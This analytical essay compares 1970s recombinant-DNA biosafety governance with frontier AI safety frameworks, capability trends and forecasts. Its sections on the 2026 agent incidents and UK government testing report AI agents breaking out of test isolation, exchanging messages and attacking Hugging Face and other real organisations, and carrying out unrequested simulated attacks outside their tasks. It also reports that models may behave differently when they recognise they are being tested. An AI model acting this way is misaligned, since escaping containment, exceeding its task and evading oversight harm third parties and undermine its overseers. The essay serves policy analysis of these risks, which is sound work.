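AI labs have started to check their customers. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security professionals fewer restrictions on defensive work. When Anthropic tightened its filters on dangerous biology in May 2025, it allowed exemptions for vetted customers with a legitimate need.

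The aim is the same as when a DNA provider follows up on a flagged order. A request to find weaknesses in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief, and the AI lab can't tell which from the wording alone. Proof that the requester works for the owner's security team is useful evidence, though she could still misuse the answer or lose control of her account.

AI labs handle far more requests than DNA companies do. Suppose a lab receives a billion requests a day and its filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them. Reviewing those million false alarms at ten minutes each would take more than 20,000 people working eight-hour days. The lab therefore has to let software refuse most flagged requests and keep human checks for the far fewer people who apply for special access.

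An AI lab also has less time to run checks than a DNA company does. The company can hold an order for several days while it contacts a university, but chatbot users expect an answer in seconds, and the lab can't recall an answer it has sent. Vetting users in advance is therefore sensible, but it doesn't stop someone who fails the check from downloading an open model instead, and that model's developer can't cut off their access by closing an account.

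## Matching safeguards to hazards in biology and in AI

Customer checks are only useful if the supplier can tell which orders or requests are dangerous. Biologists in the 1970s had a similar problem with their own experiments, so they guessed how dangerous each type was, required safeguards to match, and revised the guesses as evidence came in. AI labs have copied this approach, but it's harder for them to get evidence that would correct a bad guess.

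### Physical and biological barriers

The NIH guidelines of 1976 turned Asilomar's four grades of containment into four levels of laboratory, P1 to P4. They added a second scale for the bacteria, named after *E. coli* K-12, a weak laboratory strain that doesn't normally settle in the human gut. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, set out how the two scales worked together:

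| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice in an ordinary microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that might release a fine spray |
| P3 | Air that flows inward from the corridor, and cabinets for all open work |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks and showers, where staff work through gloves attached to sealed cabinets |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 with plasmids or bacterial viruses that seldom spread |
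| EK2 | A weakened version whose inserted DNA survives outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 100 million |
| EK3 | An EK2 version that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

The guidelines allowed scientists to copy an animal virus's DNA in *E. coli* at P4 with an EK2 bacterium or at P3 with an EK3 one, so a safer bacterium could make up for a less secure laboratory. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 bacterium for approval, so in practice only the first option was open, and few laboratories met the P4 standard. Once scientists had isolated a piece of the viral DNA and shown that it contained nothing harmful, they could move the work down to P3 with EK2.

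NIH was stricter here than the scientists at Asilomar, who would have allowed the initial experiment in a moderate-risk laboratory with a weakened bacterium. It considered how bad an escape would be as well as how likely. NIH banned some experiments because a failure might do so much damage, even though Singer conceded that a P4 laboratory and a well-weakened bacterium could probably contain them.

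### The polyoma experiments

The first risk grades were mostly guesses. Berg and colleagues wrote in the Asilomar statement that estimating risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outdoors, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect an animal. They also admitted that the molecular biologists making recombinant DNA didn't usually do the experiments that could answer these questions, and would need help from infection specialists.

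The best-known tests used polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH wanted to know whether *E. coli* carrying the virus's genes could infect an animal. Polyoma suited them because it infects mice easily and leaves antibodies that a blood test can detect, but doesn't appear to infect people. Time's report from the period, *Doomsday*, described plans for "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses in a P4 laboratory, a trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH campus.

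The researchers needed to know how infectious the viral DNA was by itself. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), a study that Rowe and Martin worked on, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect them, but mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

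The team then put the whole polyoma genome into *E. coli* and gave mice the bacteria, or DNA and bacterial viruses made with them. They reported the results in *Science* in March 1979. None of the mice that ate live bacteria carrying the viral DNA became infected. Some of the injected preparations did cause infection, but far less readily than polyoma itself. In this case, at least, moving a virus's genes into a laboratory bacterium made them less dangerous.

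The environmental writer Meadows relayed criticism of the design from Susan Wright, a historian of science who had read the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant said that testing known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake, and another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Meadows also wrote that some test animals had developed tumours and that these results never appeared in a major journal. The last claim looks doubtful, since *Science* published the team's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979. But the quotations suggest that some of the planners wanted a reassuring answer, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from the results. The tests covered one virus, polyoma, and couldn't show that every other gene would be equally harmless in *E. coli*.

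### Relaxing the guidelines

NIH had begun to loosen the guidelines before the polyoma papers came out. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes a revision in many steps, beginning in the spring of 1977, when NIH's advisory committee worked on draft changes. That June, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. After more scientific meetings and long public consultation, NIH issued new guidelines in December 1978 that lowered most containment levels and exempted the experiments it considered safest.

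NIH then relaxed the guidelines further in steps (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). In January 1980 it lowered the laboratory requirements for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 percent of all recombinant DNA studies. It lowered other requirements that November, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12 altogether. By then David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, had proposed with a colleague that NIH make the guidelines voluntary and drop the penalties. In February 1982 the advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

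The polyoma tests only partly explain why the rules were relaxed. Talbot, an NIH official, credits NIH's risk experiments with providing part of the scientific support for the changes, but NIH didn't publish a plan for a full programme of such experiments until 1979, after the first big relaxation. Much of the reassurance came from expert opinion and experience. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without demonstrating any actual hazard.

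### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) openly borrowed the idea of graded containment for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 covered models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might give some information about weapons but not reliably enough to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

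Anthropic separated *deployment* risks, which come from people using a model, from *containment* risks, which come from having one at all. Containment risks include that a thief could steal the model, or that the model could escape by itself while staff were using it. At ASL-3, the company therefore promised stronger filters against misuse and enough security to keep most thieves from taking the weights.

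Anthropic also pointed out that the analogy is weaker for the higher ASLs, which would cover AI systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that already exist. The company would therefore have to act on parts of its policy before it could specify the rest.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this structure. In May 2025, the company applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was.

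The February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause regardless of competitors and moved the emphasis from fixed levels to published plans and assessments. Anthropic now describes its intended safeguards in Frontier Safety Roadmaps and evaluates the dangers of its models in Risk Reports, but it still uses capability thresholds. In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

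OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main thresholds. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Both need adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development because it might be dangerous inside the company. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the details may change.

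### Opposite directions

In biology, the required protection fell as scientists learned more, whereas AI companies have been raising theirs. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

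These are different kinds of evidence, though. K-12 was the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, and only people's knowledge of it had changed. Astra is a different and more capable model than GPT-5.3-Codex. When a model stays the same, experience with it can be as reassuring as it was in biology. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

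AI labs may well learn that particular models are safer than they feared. But they keep building stronger ones, and an old model's safety may be weak evidence that its successor is safe. Biologists would have been in a similar position if, every few months, their standard bacterium had become better at surviving outside the lab.

The starting points also differ. Singer wrote that because the hazards were speculative, containment should start high and come down only when substantial evidence supported lowering it. The AI labs' frameworks usually require a new safeguard when a model shows signs of a dangerous ability, or when the company can't rule one out. Biologists who overestimated a danger spent time and money on unnecessary precautions, whereas an AI lab that underestimates one may release a model without precautions it needs.

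### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* the next month. It found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

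On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

The Anthropic cases were something like a technician leaving a biology laboratory's door open, because people made the mistake that gave the models access to real systems. The comparison fits less well for the Hugging Face attack, where the agents did much of the work of getting out. Both companies were also testing for dangerous abilities at the time, which is awkward because the polyoma team did its riskiest work in the most secure kind of laboratory it had.

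### Who measures the danger

The biologists' tests were not fully independent. NIH paid for recombinant DNA research and wanted it to continue. Rowe sat on the NIH committee that drew up the guidelines and then helped run experiments that supported relaxing them. But he and Martin were not selling anything that depended on the result. They published their methods, and another laboratory with the right facilities could have repeated the work.

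A frontier lab typically sets the threshold, runs many of the tests and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. It also loses money if it decides that the model has. Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 and biological weapons may be correct, but an outsider would need the model without its safeguards to check that judgement.

Some outsiders do get that kind of access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. As in the polyoma experiments, the testers removed a protection to see how bad things could get. But the institute needed OpenAI's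 cooperation, while any qualified scientist could obtain K-12.

### Containing something that can look for a way out

A microbe can spread, mutate and pick up genes from other microbes, but it can't study a laboratory's security. It therefore made sense to combine physical and biological barriers. A faulty air filter, for example, doesn't help a bacterium survive sunlight. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 times (an invented figure) and their failures are unrelated, both fail together only once in a million times.

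An AI agent that gets past one barrier may be able to use the same skill on the next. If two barriers each failed once in 1,000 times, independently of each other, both would fail once in a million times. If getting past the first gave the agent an even chance of getting past the second, both would fail once in 2,000 times, which is 500 times as often. The risk also grows with the number of agents. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of finding a way out, there would be a 70 percent chance that at least one would find it. If the agents could exchange messages, that one could then tell the others.

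This can be called escape without assuming that the agents wanted freedom. According to METR, they were pursuing a narrow goal, and doing so took them into someone else's computers.

AI labs also have trouble copying the biologists' best safeguard, which is to weaken the organism itself. For a scientist who uses bacteria to copy DNA, a strain too weak to survive outdoors can be nearly as useful as a healthy one. An AI lab can weaken a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data or by giving it no access to outside systems. But an agent that can't use the internet or write software can't do much of the work that customers want from it. Removing only specific knowledge or skills is more promising. Most customers would never notice if a model lacked information about dangerous viruses, but skill at hacking is much harder to separate from general skill at programming.

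### What a passed test shows

The polyoma team knew that its tests worked because injected viral DNA had infected mice and the blood test had detected the infections. A negative result from bacteria was therefore evidence that no infection had occurred. The researchers could also make up for using few animals by giving far larger doses than an accident would likely deliver.

When an AI model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to address this by counting any ability that further training or better tools could produce for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. This allowance is sensible, but it depends on testers knowing the best techniques available.

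Unlike a mouse's antibodies, the model's behavior may also depend on whether it recognizes that it's being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that this could affect whether they misbehaved.

Even genuine good results can leave a lot of risk. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs, its failure rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, a company running a million similar tasks a day would see about 1,000 failures a day. Testers can find more failures by choosing unusually difficult or tempting situations, which is a bit like raising the dose, but they have to guess which situations those are.

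The Hugging Face attack shows that a laboratory may be slow to recognise even a spectacular failure. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic took months to find and disclose the earliest of its breaches. Biology laboratories miss accidents too, especially if an infected worker has no symptoms. But OpenAI could reconstruct much of what happened from computer records, and few microbiologists have records as detailed after a leak.

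### Early biologists were guessing too

An advocate of the precedent can fairly reply that nobody could measure the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975 either. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that scientists relied on intuition and speculation. Some reasoned from natural selection that artificial organisms would struggle to compete, while others imagined what would happen if gut bacteria changed worldwide. Answering such questions took knowledge of viruses, bacteria and epidemics that many participants probably lacked. Grace concluded that the risks were not obviously simpler or more complex to assess than those of AI.

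This suggests that AI labs can set thresholds before they can measure a danger precisely, because even rough levels can be useful. Some precautions also help even if the feared danger turns out not to exist. Grace notes that better laboratory habits were useful whatever the risk from recombinant DNA, and better protection against the theft of AI models would be too.

But the biologists could risk guessing because they had postponed the experiments they feared most, begun the rest under strict precautions, and found an organism that stayed the same long enough to test. An AI lab could copy the first two steps. It could keep a new model away from outside systems until independent testers had tried to make it misbehave, and loosen the restrictions only as results came in. The third step is harder to copy because by the time testers understand one model, the lab may already be training the next.

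## How fast each technology moved compared with forecasts

Rules, like tests, can become outdated as the technology changes. The prudent vigilance that the 2010 bioethics commission recommended works only if a government can finish a review and change the rules before the technology has changed much.

If some measure of the technology doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) during a review that takes *T* months. The commission wanted the first reviews done within 18 months. In that time, a measure that doubles every 22 months would grow 1.8-fold, and one that doubles every four months would grow 23-fold.

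### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Lawyers call this the *pacing problem*. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant of Arizona State University defines it as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* adds that lawmaking may be slowing down. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none.

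In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a related difficulty. People can control a technology early on, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this knowledge comes late because a technology's effects usually become visible only once people have built it into products and used it on a large scale.

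The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem need different remedies, although Technology Liberation Front (2018) treats the first as roughly a restatement of the second, with a hint that governments should step in early. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it still might not know what to prohibit.

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling explain that he thought society could change course more easily with many small units than with a few huge ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that standard, a laboratory bench is easier to redirect than a data centre that cost billions of dollars.

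The scientists of 1974 acted at the early stage, before many people had money at stake.

### The price of reading and writing DNA

Rob Carlson, a physicist who moved into biology, began collecting figures on the speed and cost of DNA work in 2000, often by phoning people for estimates. Carlson (2022) recalls that when he submitted the results for publication, a reviewer objected that he was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". Carlson's graphs of the data became known as Carlson curves.

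In *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (Carlson, 2005), Carlson guessed that his curves were a lower bound on future gains in laboratory productivity. He expected biology to change much faster than chips because it was cheap, whereas new generations of chips couldn't be made until factories costing billions were built. He didn't intend the curves as a precise forecast, and said he was not proposing a biological version of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

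He was right about reading DNA. In his data, the price of sequencing fell more than 15,000-fold, from 5 cents a base (one letter of DNA) in 2003 to about 0.0003 cents in 2010, halving every six months. The fall later slowed. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at $600, down from $10,000 a decade earlier.

The price of writing DNA fell more gradually. By Carlson's figures, gene synthesis went from $4 a base in 2003 to 2 cents in 2017, halving about every 22 months. Stanford's figure is steeper, a hundredfold drop between 2005 and 2015. It isn't clear that either trend has continued. In January 2026 the DNA company Elegen (2026) announced what it called industry-leading prices, starting at 7 cents a base pair. Elegen sells long, highly accurate DNA, so its prices aren't exactly comparable with Carlson's 2 cents.

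Synthesis productivity is harder to judge. *Updated, um, Carlson Curve for DNA Synthesis Productivity* (Carlson, 2007) reported that progress in commercially available machines had paused from about 2002 and then resumed. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) reported that nobody had released a new synthesis instrument or relevant performance figures since 2008. Carlson is sure that companies' private machines have improved, but outsiders can't measure by how much. A government that wanted to monitor this technology would have had no public data on the most important machines for 17 years.

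Carlson attributes the weak market to how little DNA a customer needs. A better phone needs more transistors, so demand for transistors keeps growing. But someone who has designed a useful gene can put one copy into a microbe and let the microbe multiply. As far as Carlson could tell in 2022, the industry's total sales had hardly grown in ten years, because prices fell about as fast as demand rose. Many DNA synthesis companies went bankrupt or were absorbed by larger ones.

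### Drugs and fuels

The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues concluded in 2010 that synthetic biology was capable of "significant but limited achievements posing limited risks". It considered creating life from chemicals alone a remote prospect, and thought few people had the money or skill to turn a published genome into a working virus. But it expected progress to speed up dramatically, and it named products that were supposed to arrive soon.

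The best-known example was artemisinin, a malaria drug extracted from sweet wormwood. Researchers at the University of California had engineered microbes to make a chemical precursor of the drug, and the commission expected sales to begin in 2012. The drug company Sanofi started production in 2013. According to Discover, it planned to make 35 tons that year and 50 to 60 tons a year by 2014. Genetic Literacy Project reports that the plant could make almost 60 tonnes, about a third of what the world needed.

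Sanofi began selling drugs made with artemisinin from yeast in 2014, only two years later than the commission expected. In 2015 it made no artemisinin from yeast, as Scientific American's *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance* recounts, and it put the factory up for sale. The Gates Foundation had spent $64 million on the technology, according to KFF's *Market Forces Negatively Affect Prospects For Increased Role Of Semi-Synthetic Artemisinin*. The yeast worked, but farmers had grown so much wormwood that the natural drug was cheaper.

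Biofuels did worse. The commission expected them to be the field's first large-scale products, some of them within a few years, and named companies already working on them. Joule planned to start commercial development of fuel from engineered algae in 2012, and closed in 2017. Solazyme, which had delivered 1,500 gallons of algal jet fuel to the US Navy, turned to food ingredients and went bankrupt under a new name in 2017. LS9's owners sold it to a biodiesel company in 2014. Microbes that made fuel in a laboratory could not make it cheaply enough in large tanks to compete with oil.

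Amyris, which had helped develop the artemisinin yeast, gave up on mass-market fuel in 2012 and moved into ingredients for cosmetics. It filed for bankruptcy in August 2023 and emerged the next year as a smaller private company. Zymergen raised $500 million when it went public in April 2021. Four months later it said it expected no product revenue that year, and its shares collapsed. Ginkgo Bioworks, which designs organisms for other companies, bought Zymergen in 2022. Ginkgo had gone public in September 2021 at a valuation of about $15 billion, and its shares lost more than 95 percent of their value over the next three years.

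Some technologies advanced faster than the commission expected. It said scientists might build vaccines directly from a virus's genetic sequence, but warned that this approach could prove no better than existing methods. In 2020, Moderna gave a volunteer the first dose of an RNA vaccine against Covid-19 about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence.

The ability to read and write DNA improved roughly as fast as people hoped in 2005, but products that had to be cheap in bulk fell far behind. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) still describes synthetic biology as emerging and calls cheaper biomanufacturing essential. The commercial failures are only partly reassuring about risk, because they came mainly from the difficulty of manufacturing in large quantities at a profit, and someone who wanted to cause harm would not need a profit.

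### Measured trends in AI

The non-profit METR publishes the most widely quoted measure of AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

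The horizon's doubling time depends on which years are counted. In METR's January 2026 figures, it is about seven months for the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic later estimated roughly four months. Britain's AI Security Institute also estimated roughly four months, using METR's stricter measure, which is based on tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model that fails half the time may also be of little use to someone who can't easily check its work.

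Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. GPT-4 scored 125.8, and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 142.3. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear sign of further acceleration.

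Some benchmarks have become obsolete within months. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions, and reported a best AI score of 0.5 percent around its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in September, or 99.9 percent with software that let it manage its memory using a method OpenAI had designed. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026.

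High scores can also reflect bad tests. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems between those two results. OpenAI stopped trusting a popular programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that models had seen some of its problems during training and that many of its tests rejected correct answers.

### AI forecasts

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the actual figure was 50 percent. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert it surveyed still seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

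People have more often overestimated how quickly AI would change work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later Anthropic reported a share of just over 80 percent at its own company, which had strong reasons to use the technology.

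Amodei's forecast was too early but not absurd, since Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Biofuel companies missed their forecasts by much more. But biology's record suggests that extrapolating technical performance is easier than predicting what people will manage to do with the technology.

### Twenty-three months

NIH released its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the July 1974 letter that asked scientists to pause some experiments. The table shows how much various quantities would change over the same period:

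| Quantity | Time to double (or for the price to halve) | Change in 23 months |
|---|---|---|
| Price of gene synthesis, 2003 to 2017 | 22 months | 2-fold |
| Price of DNA sequencing, 2003 to 2010 | 6 months | 14-fold |
| AI task length, METR's series since 2019 | 7 months | 10-fold |
| AI task length, later estimates from 2026 | 4 months | 54-fold |
| AI task length since 2024, METR's January 2026 figures | 89 days | about 230-fold |

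The 54-fold figure is 2^(23/4). Suppose a committee began writing rules when AI agents could do tasks that take a person 16 hours, or two working days. By the time it finished, agents would be able to do tasks that take 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

This is an extrapolation, and the result varies by more than a factor of 20 depending on which estimate of the doubling time is used. Measured growth in the time horizon was smaller, at 17-fold over the 23 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 25 points higher than o1, which came out 21 months earlier.

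The 54-fold growth in task length does not mean 54 times as much danger. An AI model could give someone dangerous advice in a single short answer, and five months of reconciling accounts may be harmless. Longer tasks matter most for risks that involve an agent working unsupervised, such as a long hacking campaign. Safeguards may also improve over the same period.

The use of AI also lags behind its abilities. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but their software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does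 that translate to final outputs?* (2026). This lag gives governments extra time to deal with harms from widespread use, but not with accidents during a lab's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Did biology have more time?

The 1970s don't fit very well with the explanation that biology's self-regulation succeeded because the field developed slowly enough for voluntary rules to catch up. Investors and scientists founded Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, two months before NIH released its guidelines. By 1978 its researchers had bacteria making human insulin.

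The biologists had time because they stopped the experiments that worried them most. The hazards from those experiments hardly grew between July 1974 and February 1975, whatever the rest of the field did, and interim rules were ready when the pause ended. At a doubling time of four months, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone growth of about 27 percent, and only at that company.

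The slow-field explanation is more plausible for gene synthesis, although the hazard seems to have developed more slowly than the tools. Scientists made poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002, and the IGSC announced its screening protocol in November 2009. In those seven years, by Carlson's figures, the price of gene synthesis fell from $8 to 39 cents a base, about 20-fold. Cheap DNA alone wasn't enough to cause a disaster, because working with viruses still took scarce skills and equipment. If it had been enough, the companies might have acted too late.

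Governments also made little use of the time they had. *Can We Globally Govern Synthetic Biology Before Disaster?* describes a limited international response to each of several demonstrations of what scientists could now do, including the poliovirus and 1918 influenza work and the 2017 synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. For about five years, delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, barely mentioned the poliovirus experiment. The essay attributes the limited response to uncertainty about the threat, since after each demonstration people could still argue that a real attack was too difficult. The United States did more. The poliovirus work helped prompt an influential expert report and then a national advisory board on biosecurity.

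Slow progress therefore made voluntary rules less likely to fail, but people still had to be worried enough to create them before a disaster.

### Rules that companies can change quickly

An AI company could reply that speed favors self-regulation. If technology changes faster than legislatures can act, the rules should come from people who can rewrite them in weeks. Marchant makes a version of this case for *soft law*, meaning guidelines, codes and standards that courts can't enforce directly. Soft law is also easier to test and abandon than binding law. He recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but as of 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

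Marchant doesn't think self-regulation is the best kind of soft law. His example of effective soft law is stem cell research, where scientists follow agreed standards because leading journals won't publish their work otherwise. He and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public enforcement mechanism. He also expects companies to resist guidelines that would reduce their profits.

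AI companies react fast in an emergency. OpenAI halted some training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, which no legislature could have done. The companies' formal policies change more slowly. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it 16 months later, in April 2025. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold in that time. NIH took 30 months to loosen its first guidelines, but the bacterium those guidelines covered had stayed the same.

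A company that can tighten its rules quickly can also relax them quickly. A single revision of Anthropic's rules removed its unconditional promise to pause. NIH also relaxed its rules, but it first consulted the public and had an advisory committee vote, so outsiders could object before the change took effect.

The labs' best answer to the pacing problem is to tie new safeguards to a model's test results instead of a calendar. If a lab tests its models at every doubling of ability, ability can only double between reviews, however fast the technology moves. This works only if the tests stay hard enough to measure the next doubling. METR's tasks already can't do that for models that can handle work that takes a skilled person more than 16 hours, and Epoch AI has declared the hardest FrontierMath problems too easy to tell the best models apart. Harder problems take months to write, and timing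 a skilled person on a five-month task even once is slow and expensive.

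## AI that designs biology: biosecurity rule or AI rule

AI that designs proteins and genomes links biology and AI, so a failure in one field can weaken the other's safeguards. A DNA company's screening software may fail to recognise a sequence designed by a model that somebody else released, and a university may release its model freely because it expects DNA companies to catch any misuse.

### Tools that design and chatbots that advise

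A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. The University of Washington's ProteinMPNN takes a shape and generates a chain that should fold into it. Genome models are trained to predict the next letter of DNA, so they can generate long sequences.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term *biological design tool* for models of this kind and contrasted them with chatbots. In Sandbrink's terms, chatbots lower the barriers to misuse, because by explaining methods and troubleshooting experiments they could help more people do what experts can already do. Design tools raise the ceiling of harm, because they could help experts do what nobody can do yet.

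He called many of these risks speculative. Three years later, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found no published study in which scientists had shown that a new human pathogen designed by AI worked.

Sandbrink's distinction is also getting harder to maintain. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's chatbot Claude has designed proteins that worked in laboratory tests, and that AI agents can run specialised tools for their users. Someone who can't operate a design tool might soon be able to ask a chatbot to run it.

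### The novice trial

The best evidence on laboratory advice comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus. Nobody taught them the methods. In one group, 76 people could use only the ordinary internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

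The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), not a significant difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. People with chatbots tended to get further through the steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

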